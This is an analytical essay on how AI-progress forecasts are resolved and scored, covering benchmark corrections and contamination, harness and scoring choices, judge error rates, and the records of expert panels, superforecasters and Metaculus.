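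The new framework also affected a question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI now tracked biological and chemical capabilities together and moved nuclear and radiological ones to a list for further research. The survey's interim review, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, concluded that the question would be impossible to resolve, but the final results list it as a yes. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old threshold, because it could meaningfully help people with basic training create a CBRN threat.

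The median forecast on this question was 30%, so resolving it as yes added a Brier penalty of 0.49. Both rulings are defensible, but if the organisers had kept to their interim view, the survey would contain no evidence that forecasters underestimated this risk.

### Corrected and discredited benchmarks

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems with answers that a computer can check. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* resolved no. One reason forecasters had listed against a yes was that about 10% of the problems probably contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all the problems in a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

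If more than 15% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that solves everything correctly can't score 85%. Some of FrontierMath's errors may have been minor, so the 42% figure isn't enough to work out the highest possible score. The errors probably didn't affect this ruling, because scores were far below the threshold. One forecaster cited a recent result of 49%, while AI Digest settled its own survey's FrontierMath question at 40.7%. If the threshold had been 45%, the outcome would have depended on which figure was used.

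A correction causes more trouble if it comes while a question is still open. The hardest tier of FrontierMath had 50 problems before the correction and 43 after it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, scored 97.6% on the corrected tier in September 2026, or about 42 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* If the old set had contained seven more problems with wrong official answers, the same answers would have scored 84%. A question from 2025 about passing 90% could therefore resolve yes on one version and no on the other.

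SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, has lost credibility without a correction. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and that the training data of leading models included some of the benchmark's problems. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

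The audit makes the AI Digest survey's result on this benchmark harder to interpret. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to that level, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But the audit's figure of 59.4% of 138 problems comes to 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the 88% forecast may have been too high more because of faulty problems than because forecasters overestimated the models.

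Some models did pass faulty problems. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems in the set had been solved by at least one model, which leaves about 65 that none had solved. If the audit was right that 82 were faulty, models must have passed more than a dozen of those, either by happening to write what the tests required or by having memorized the expected solution.

None of this requires annulling the question, since the published score still exists and the question named it. The ruling provides less evidence about programming ability than forecasters expected when they answered. The problem could be worse for a question about the end of 2026. If developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, the best published score won't change, and the question will resolve on an old result.

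### One model with several scores

A model's score can depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported on the same day that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context.

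A question might ask whether an AI system will score above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. One judge could rule no based on the score with the standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison between models. Another could rule yes based on a higher score with a different harness, because an AI "system" can include the software around the model. The question has to name the harness as well as the source, since both scores come from the foundation.

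The choice of scoring method can matter even more. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours under different scoring choices, and METR didn't consider the figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about 18 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. A forecast of 40 hours could look far too high or far too low, depending on the scoring choice.

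Sometimes nobody has tested the strongest models. The AI Digest survey asked for the best score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. The median forecast was 1.1, and the question resolved at 1.13, which Gemini 3 Pro scored on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had evaluated them. If so, the forecast was too low, even though it looks accurate against the recorded result.

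### METR's changing scale

METR released version 1.1 of its time-horizon measure in January 2026. Forecasters who had studied version 1.0 then had to ask how the old numbers related to the new ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined this using seven AI systems with results on both versions. It is a single-author preprint, so its conclusions need more checking than those of an established method.

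Costa fitted a straight line from the logarithms of the version 1.0 time horizons to those of the version 1.1 horizons. A slope of 1 would mean that version 1.1 multiplied every horizon by the same factor. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, two models whose horizons differ by a factor of 16 on version 1.0 differ by a factor of about 28 on version 1.1. Horizons that doubled every 120 days on version 1.0 would double about every 100 days on version 1.1.

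If that estimate is right, someone could correctly extend the old trend and still underestimate the new figure. But the evidence for a changed slope is weak. The interval almost includes 1, and Costa calculates that detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. The method also ignores error in the old measurements.

METR revised its time horizon estimates again in March 2026, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowering those of some recent models by up to 20%. A model recorded at 11 hours could fall below 9, so a question with a threshold of 10 hours would need a rule about whether later corrections count.

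The measure also has an upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". That is enough to resolve a question about passing 12 hours but not one about passing 40. Ruling no on the 40-hour question would be unjustified, because the model's time horizon could be above 40 hours and the current tasks could not reliably show it.

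A scorer can still use part of the result with the censored logarithmic score, putting 16 hours in place of the cut-off date. Someone who gave values above 16 hours a 25% chance would get a penalty of 1.39, and someone who gave them 60% would get 0.51. But the result can't show whether a forecast of 20 hours was closer than one of 200. Forecasts of the time horizon at 80% success can be fully scored for longer, because that horizon is always shorter than the one at 50%.

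### How judging errors distort a record

Even when the criteria are clear, judges make mistakes. If a forecaster's events happen with probability q, and judges give the wrong yes/no ruling a fraction e of the time, the share recorded as yes is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives many events a 2% chance, and 5% of the rulings are wrong. Judges correctly record 1.9% of the events as having happened and wrongly record another 4.9%, so the events seem to happen 6.8% of the time. Out of 200 such events, judges would record about 14 as having happened, when only about 4 did.

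| Stated probability (correct) | Recorded frequency with 2% of rulings wrong | Recorded frequency with 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 86% |
| 98% | 96.1% | 93.2% |

Wrong rulings make a calibrated forecaster seem overconfident, because unlikely events appear to happen too often and likely events too rarely. Forecasters who know about the errors should adjust for them, since a proper score rewards an accurate forecast of the ruling. If 5% of rulings are wrong, the best forecast for an event with a true probability of 2% is 6.8%.

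The table assumes that judges are equally likely to make either mistake. Judges who tend to believe company announcements may wrongly rule yes more often than no. If they recorded 5% of the true noes as yes and made no other errors, events given a 10% chance would appear to happen 14.5% of the time, and events given a 90% chance would appear to happen 90.5% of the time. The forecasts would then seem to underestimate AI progress slightly.

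Bosse and colleagues measured the error rate of an automated judge. Three AI agents based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and ruled on each of their 1,499 questions, and another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, ruled on the 131 where those three disagreed. The expert who reviewed 100 of the questions by hand, at an average of 13 minutes each, found 4 errors in these rulings. The researchers' estimate of the error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. (It is higher than 4% because their method starts by assuming that every error rate is equally likely.)

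Only two of the four errors were a yes recorded as a no or the reverse, so the 2% column of the table is closer to what the researchers found. In the other two, the system answered a question it should have annulled. It annulled 5 of the 1,499 questions, but judging by the human check, nearly 60 should have been annulled. On their own, the Gemini agents would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues found that these agents tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the question's criteria allowed that source.

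### Ways to make rulings more reliable

Using several judges or sources reduces errors only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. But judges that share a flaw will be wrong together, as the Gemini agents were about annulment. For AI capabilities, there is often no second source. In Costa's sample of public evidence, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. The sample isn't a complete record of the field, but many forecasts depend on METR alone.

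An expert council can handle situations that the question's author didn't foresee. Metaculus appoints Resolution Councils of one or more people for questions it considers potentially among the most important 1% on the platform. A council is most useful if forecasters know who is on it before they answer. In 2016, two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell food made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, they eventually needed an arbiter, who had to decide what the bet meant as well as who had won. Forecasters who know a council's members can consider how those members tend to think, but their forecasts then partly reflect the members' opinions.

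Partial outcomes keep some information that annulment would throw away. A judge could record the disputed ARC-AGI-3 question as 0.5, halfway between no and yes. The choice between the two methods also changes the best forecast. A forecaster who puts the chance of a clear yes at 10%, a clear no at 60% and a dispute at 30% should report 25% if disputes count as 0.5, but 14% if they lead to annulment. Question writers should therefore say in advance how they will treat disputes.

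Splitting a question into several is often better than recording a fractional result. Separate questions about the Turing test, the Winograd challenge, the SAT and the Atari game would show which tests AI has passed, although they would no longer require one system to pass them all.

Fallback clauses cover problems that the question writer can foresee. The persuasion question could have stated that it would resolve no, or close unscored, if OpenAI stopped rating persuasion. When a question has no such clause, Metaculus tries to replace a defunct or inadequate source with an equivalent one. Judges then have to decide whether the replacement is equivalent, which isn't obvious for a benchmark with corrected answers and fewer problems. Another common clause, "the last published value counts", makes the ruling easy but may settle a question about December with a score from February.

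A question can also specify a fixed version of a benchmark, including the harness and the scoring method. This is the best protection against the scale changing before the question is settled, but it preserves any mistakes in that version, and someone has to keep running the old version. When a benchmark changes, Costa recommends testing the same systems, chosen from across the range of scores, on both versions. A judge could then convert a new result to the old scale and say how uncertain the conversion is.

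All these remedies make questions more precise, but a precise question may not measure the broader concern behind it. The general-AI question excludes a system that can do most office work but can't explore 24 rooms of an Atari game, while a much less useful system might qualify through special training. The persuasion question was about OpenAI's rating, which could have stayed the same while models became far more persuasive. This is a serious objection to relying on a single strict question to represent a broad concern. Looser wording doesn't fully solve the problem, because it leaves more to the judges and makes it more likely that forecasters are answering different questions.

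Forecasting platforms could ask two questions about the same subject, one settled by a fixed test and the other by a named panel that judges whether AI has reached the broader goal. If forecasters gave a 60% chance that a system would pass the test by 2030 and a 20% chance that the panel would say yes by then, they would probably expect AI to pass the test without achieving what the test was meant to measure.

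## How expert panels and superforecasters have scored

The main scored comparison of experts with superforecasters on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Older records are more limited, but in a 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated when machines would reach a list of milestones. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.21 in a later analysis, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected each milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected it sooner by the same factor, so the group's forecasts were not clearly too early or too late overall.

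Forecasters in the early 2020s underestimated AI progress. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict scores on two benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition maths problems. The best score on MATH was 50.3%, in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023. Accounts differ on who did worst. Sarma and colleagues write that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the widest margins, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress by more than the forecasters did.

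### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes tournaments of this kind as a way to hold people accountable for short-term accuracy while trying new ways to advance debates about the long term.

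Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online, at first within their own group and later in groups that mixed experts with superforecasters (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it also wanted participants to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, but the arguments changed few minds. The institute's first report on the results, introduced in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, found that the two groups disagreed most about the risk from AI.

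By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute used standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' scores varied, to report differences in accuracy. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median participant did better than about 84% of participants. The institute also compared participants with educated members of the public and with two simple formulas, "no change" and "the current trend continues".

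### The forecasts on AI

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities that both groups gave to the actual outcomes, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the logarithmic penalty for each. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' penalty | Superforecasters' penalty |
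|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.54 | 2.38 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 2.45 | 3.77 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 1.55 | 2.60 |

The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. The experts' Brier score on it was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The difference between the groups is clearer in their logarithmic scores, 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters, because the experts had thought the result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had.

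For the three benchmarks, each percentage depends partly on how wide a range of scores counts as "the outcome". A forecaster who sensibly spread probability across several ranges might give only 20% to the one where the score landed. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, since both forecast the same outcomes.

Multiplying the four probability ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. But the outcomes are correlated, and if the four questions together were only as informative as one, the odds would be between 2 and 4 to 1. The experts probably had the better view of AI in 2022, but four related questions can't establish much more than that.

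### Level overall and far apart on AI

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant.

The four AI questions have little effect on an average across all 38. If we treat each AI result as a yes/no event that happened, the experts' average Brier score on the four is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. To match the experts overall, the superforecasters needed an average advantage of 0.028 on the other 34 questions. A forecaster gains roughly that much by saying 5% when a rival says 17% and the event doesn't happen. These figures are only a rough guide because three of the four AI questions asked for a number.

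The climate questions suggest where some of that advantage came from.

| Quantity in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The superforecasters were closer on both climate questions. They had expected less progress than the experts in climate technology, as they had in AI. This made them less accurate on AI, which advanced faster than either group expected, and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which advanced more slowly. Two climate questions are too few to prove that superforecasters are generally cautious, but they show how an average across topics can hide opposite errors. A score that also covers carbon capture and nuclear weapons is therefore a poor guide to which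 group to trust on AI.

### Simple formulas and the gain from medians

The members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical one at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Experts and superforecasters evidently had some relevant knowledge, but individual participants did not beat either of the two formulas.

The choice of questions explains part of this. Many were about unlikely events, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, that didn't happen. A "no change" forecast assigns such an event 0% and gets a perfect score, while a careful forecaster who says 2% gets a small penalty. Other questions were about quantities that barely move from year to year. "No change" would have been a terrible forecast for the AI benchmarks, so its good overall score isn't a reason to use it for AI.

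The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. The institute found weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of "no change" and no evidence that they beat a forecast that the trend would continue. A median helps because individual mistakes, such as one person's careless 40% or another's careless 1%, have little effect on it. But it doesn't correct a mistake that most people share, so if nearly everyone puts the chance of an Olympiad gold below 10%, the median will be below 10% too.

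### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts were more credible. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

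This result counts against the claim that good forecasters have settled the argument about AI risk, since those in this tournament took no common side. But it isn't evidence that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because the institute compared accuracy with the risk estimates themselves, not with how accurate those estimates will turn out to be. Suppose the true risk lies in the middle of the range, and the best forecasters cluster around it while the worst scatter evenly on both sides. Short-run skill would then predict long-run accuracy well, but the correlation between short-run accuracy and the risk estimates would still be zero.

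The data could also have missed a modest correlation. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the short-run scores also makes real correlations look weaker. As a made-up example, if only 30% of the variation in those scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.27 would show up as about 0.15. The actual percentage is unknown, but some weakening is likely. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in a chapter on finding skilled forecasters, describe needing more than 100 questions that resolve soon for reliable performance scores, and the tournament has 38 so far. The participants were also a select group, so their skill probably varied less than in the general population, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

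There is good evidence that forecasting skill lasts over shorter periods. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that psychological traits help to predict who will do well when little is known about people's past results, but that past accuracy becomes the better guide as results accumulate. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026), found that superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The same article reports that the institute's July 2026 analysis suggested AI systems performed about as well as superforecasters on an evolving set of questions. These findings don't show whether skill lasts over 25 or 75 years.

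The next questions from the tournament resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The superforecasters' logarithmic penalty will be 4.61 if he does and 0.01 if he doesn't, while the experts' will be 2.41 or 0.09. A yes would therefore separate the groups' scores far more than a no, and a no would be weak evidence that the superforecasters had been right to go so low.

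The institute continues to collect forecasts that nobody can fully check for decades. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current panel should produce a much larger record on AI. It began in June 2025, gets new questions every month and is due to run through 2028. Its 339 founding experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Of the industry members, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

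Panelists give percentiles for most quantities and write down their reasons. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The institute usually publishes the median of the experts' medians. For questions with several possible answers, it publishes averages instead, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

The medians alone don't show how much the experts disagree. When asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI, the top quarter of experts gave median forecasts of 50% or more, and the bottom quarter gave less than 10%. Across the questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to uncertainty within each expert's forecast and 51% to disagreement between experts.

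That split matters for checking calibration. The combined spread is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own spread. If the combined spread is the right measure of uncertainty and the distributions are bell curves, only about 36% of outcomes would fall within the middle half of a typical expert's distribution, where 50% should. Individual experts would then be overconfident even though the panel as a whole was calibrated, so a scorer has to say whether they are testing individual experts or the panel.

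Experts' forecasts seem to depend little on their field. Of 408 comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 32 were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance. Scoring is therefore more likely to identify good individual forecasters than a profession whose forecasts deserve more weight.

### Early results from the panel

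In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, at least 19 points above the median forecast.

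However, a reader commented that the benchmark had only 15 problems, and that the four leading models had each solved one when the institute asked the question. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the median forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two. The four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that AI systems could collectively solve. The forecast was still far too low on the question asked, but a gap of three problems is an unreliable measure of how badly the experts misjudged AI's programming ability.

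The spring 2026 forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success may also prove too low. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, close to those of the superforecasters (3.5) and the public (3). The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

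The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the horizon would double about every seven months from the 1.5 hours at the start of the survey. If it doubled every four months instead, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The question may not resolve cleanly, because METR has had difficulty measuring the strongest models. If METR published no further reliable results in 2026, the question could resolve at 3.1 hours, which would make the experts look accurate.

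An earlier maths forecast looks much worse. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026, so AI has very likely already passed the experts' figure on the easier tiers.

All three forecasts now look too low, or soon may, but their questions can close early, which biases the early results towards showing forecasts that were too low. A best score can pass a forecast of 14% within a month, while a forecast of 90% can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. The panel's forecasts on slower-moving subjects, such as employment, will be a fairer test of whether its members underestimate AI in general or mainly underestimate benchmark scores.

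Superforecasters have moved closer to the experts. In the first wave and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The superforecasters' medians for the time horizon and for AGI are now slightly more aggressive than the experts'. Someone who decided after the 2022 tournament to trust experts over superforecasters on AI would now get similar forecasts from either group.

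### Questions that the panel will settle by vote

Some of the panel's questions have no outside source to settle them. For these, the institute plans to ask the panelists later and use their answers as the outcome, a method called intersubjective resolution. In the first wave, for example, panelists forecast what share of the panel will say at the end of 2030 that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matches events. The average forecast for "rapid" was 23%, a share that the institute first reported as a probability.

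In November 2025, Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that an expected share of votes isn't a probability. In Bouchard's example, someone who thinks a volcano has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 expects either nearly all volcanologists or nearly none to say in 2050 that it erupted, rather than 51% of them.

The force of this objection depends on how answers are scored. If the penalty is the squared error, the best answer is the average of the possible vote shares, weighted by their chances. If the volcanologists are unanimous, that average is 51%, which equals the probability. If the penalty is the absolute error, the best answer in the same case is 100%. The blogger titotal, who took up Bouchard's criticism in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, notes that the institute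 uses squared error. An expert's answer would therefore equal their probability of rapid progress if they expected every panelist to judge correctly whether it had happened.

Few people would expect such agreement about AI. The next table shows, with invented figures, what an answer of 23% would mean under different assumptions about the vote.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
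|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The published 23% can't be converted back into the panelists' beliefs about AI, because nobody asked them how they expected the vote to go. titotal also doubts that they all answered the question as written. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted to having misread it. The institute's own report had confused the vote share with a probability, so more than one panelist probably had too.

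The institute corrected the wording but defended the question. It argued mainly that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and that without an agreed ruling it can't score anyone or reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that it is useful to ask even a stubborn person what their peers will say. For example, if Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, his forecast of the panel's vote can still be informative. titotal replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone might answer 50% because they think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or because they think the panelists will choose at random.

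Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. That is fair for the report as a whole, but this question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and the institute had made the result central to the comparison with company leaders.

Bouchard also objected that no scenario was close to stagnation, which may have led panelists to take substantial progress as their starting point. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI completes about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that the wording "best matching" lets people who expect less than the slow scenario choose it anyway, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached it. This explains how a sceptic should vote, but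 the descriptions may still have raised panelists' expectations. The institute could test this by showing different scenarios to randomly chosen halves of the panel.

titotal suggests asking people directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking for the probability that each one will get the most votes. The direct answer would show what they believe about AI, and the institute could score the other. This is a good solution, and it costs only one extra question.

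Another weakness of voting is that the judges are also the forecasters. A panelist who predicted rapid progress may be slower to admit in 2030 that it didn't happen. One biased vote among hundreds hardly matters, but a panel whose members share a bias would confirm its own forecasts.

### The panel's date for AGI

In spring 2026 the institute also based its AGI question on a vote, but avoided the confusion by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This either happens or doesn't, so the answer is an ordinary probability.

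To meet the definition, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, and on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. It must be commercially available, so a system that its developer kept for internal use would not qualify. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

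The median expert gave an 80% chance of a majority agreeing before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 80% gives rough unconditional ones.

| Year | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |

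On these figures, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050. This is approximate because the medians may come from different people. The headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the condition, the strict definition and the vote.

Even so, the panel's forecasts differ greatly from those of company leaders. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Part of the gap may arise because he described a different event, with no limit on cost and no requirement to succeed in every occupation. He also gave no probability. The panel's dates can at least be scored if its members are still voting when those dates arrive. Early benchmark results give some reason to suspect that the dates are too late, but they don't show by how much, since a model can solve hard maths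 problems years before it can replace a top professional in every office job.

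## How open platforms, public surveys and published scenarios have scored

The Forecasting Research Institute picks its panel members, while open platforms and public surveys accept anyone who wants to answer, so their scores depend partly on who responds. In a published scenario, a few authors tell one detailed story, usually without giving it a probability.

### Metaculus's AI questions up to 2023

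In March 2023 a critic calculated that the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions and called this close to chance. Metaculus replied with a review of every resolved AI question on its site, 64 of them yes/no and 88 numerical.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
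| Always 50%, or a flat distribution | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted forecast gives more influence to forecasters with good records and then pushes the result further from the middle. To calculate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), Metaculus rescaled every question's range to 0 to 1.

The critic's 0.237 came from a small subset of the questions. Both sides accepted 0.207 for the full set but disagreed about what it meant. Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same probabilities as the community. This forecaster scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the platform concluded that it was wrong to call the forecasts near chance.

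That conclusion doesn't follow from the simulation. The simulation shows that the community may have been well calibrated, but a forecaster who always states the base rate is also well calibrated. If 29% of the 64 questions resolved yes, a constant forecast of 29% would have scored 0.206, as good as the community's score. On yes/no questions, the review compared the community with a constant 50% forecast and with random guessing, which averages 0.33, but not with the base rate.

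Metaculus's scores of 0.096 on numerical questions and 0.207 on yes/no questions aren't really comparable, though Metaculus also reported, based on them, that forecasters did better on the numerical ones. The CRPS, used for numerical questions, averages Brier scores over every possible threshold, and many thresholds are easy. If everyone knows that a value will land between 40 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, four-fifths of the scale adds almost nothing to the penalty. The comparison with a flat distribution is fairer. The community's penalty was 44% lower, though a flat distribution is easy to beat.

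The weighted forecast did worse than the plain median on numerical questions. A Metaculus researcher explained in the comments that the community had been overconfident on the AI questions it got most wrong, and that making its forecasts more extreme had worsened this. A reader asked for the data and code because Metaculus was grading itself. The researcher pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code.

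### The Open Philanthropy tournament

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little, which an average score doesn't show. It used questions that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, with prize money for accurate forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously.

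For each question, Prieto took Metaculus's weighted forecast at closing time and found where the actual value fell in it (the PIT value). Prieto reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so a high PIT value always meant that forecasters had expected too little progress. Across all 69 questions, the PIT values were spread evenly enough that a statistical test found no bias.

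Prieto then separated the questions by subject and found errors that had cancelled out in the combined test. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of papers in various branches of machine learning. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, but that error could be due to chance.

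Some of the overestimates were severe. When an outcome fell below a forecast's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. A calibrated forecaster would expect four outcomes between the 10th and 50th percentiles for every one below the 10th.

Prieto warns against reading too much into the non-benchmark results. The computing questions relied partly on a list of the world's largest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations rather than AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend mostly on conference deadlines. Forecasters who overestimated these figures may therefore not have overestimated AI progress. Most of the questions also resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

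Accuracy was modest overall. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat distribution. On Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, where higher is better and a flat distribution gets zero, the AI forecasts averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. The AI questions may have been harder. Prieto found no sign that forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. Prieto also found no sign that forecasts were more accurate on questions with more forecasters, although every question had at least 25.

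### The AI Digest survey for 2025

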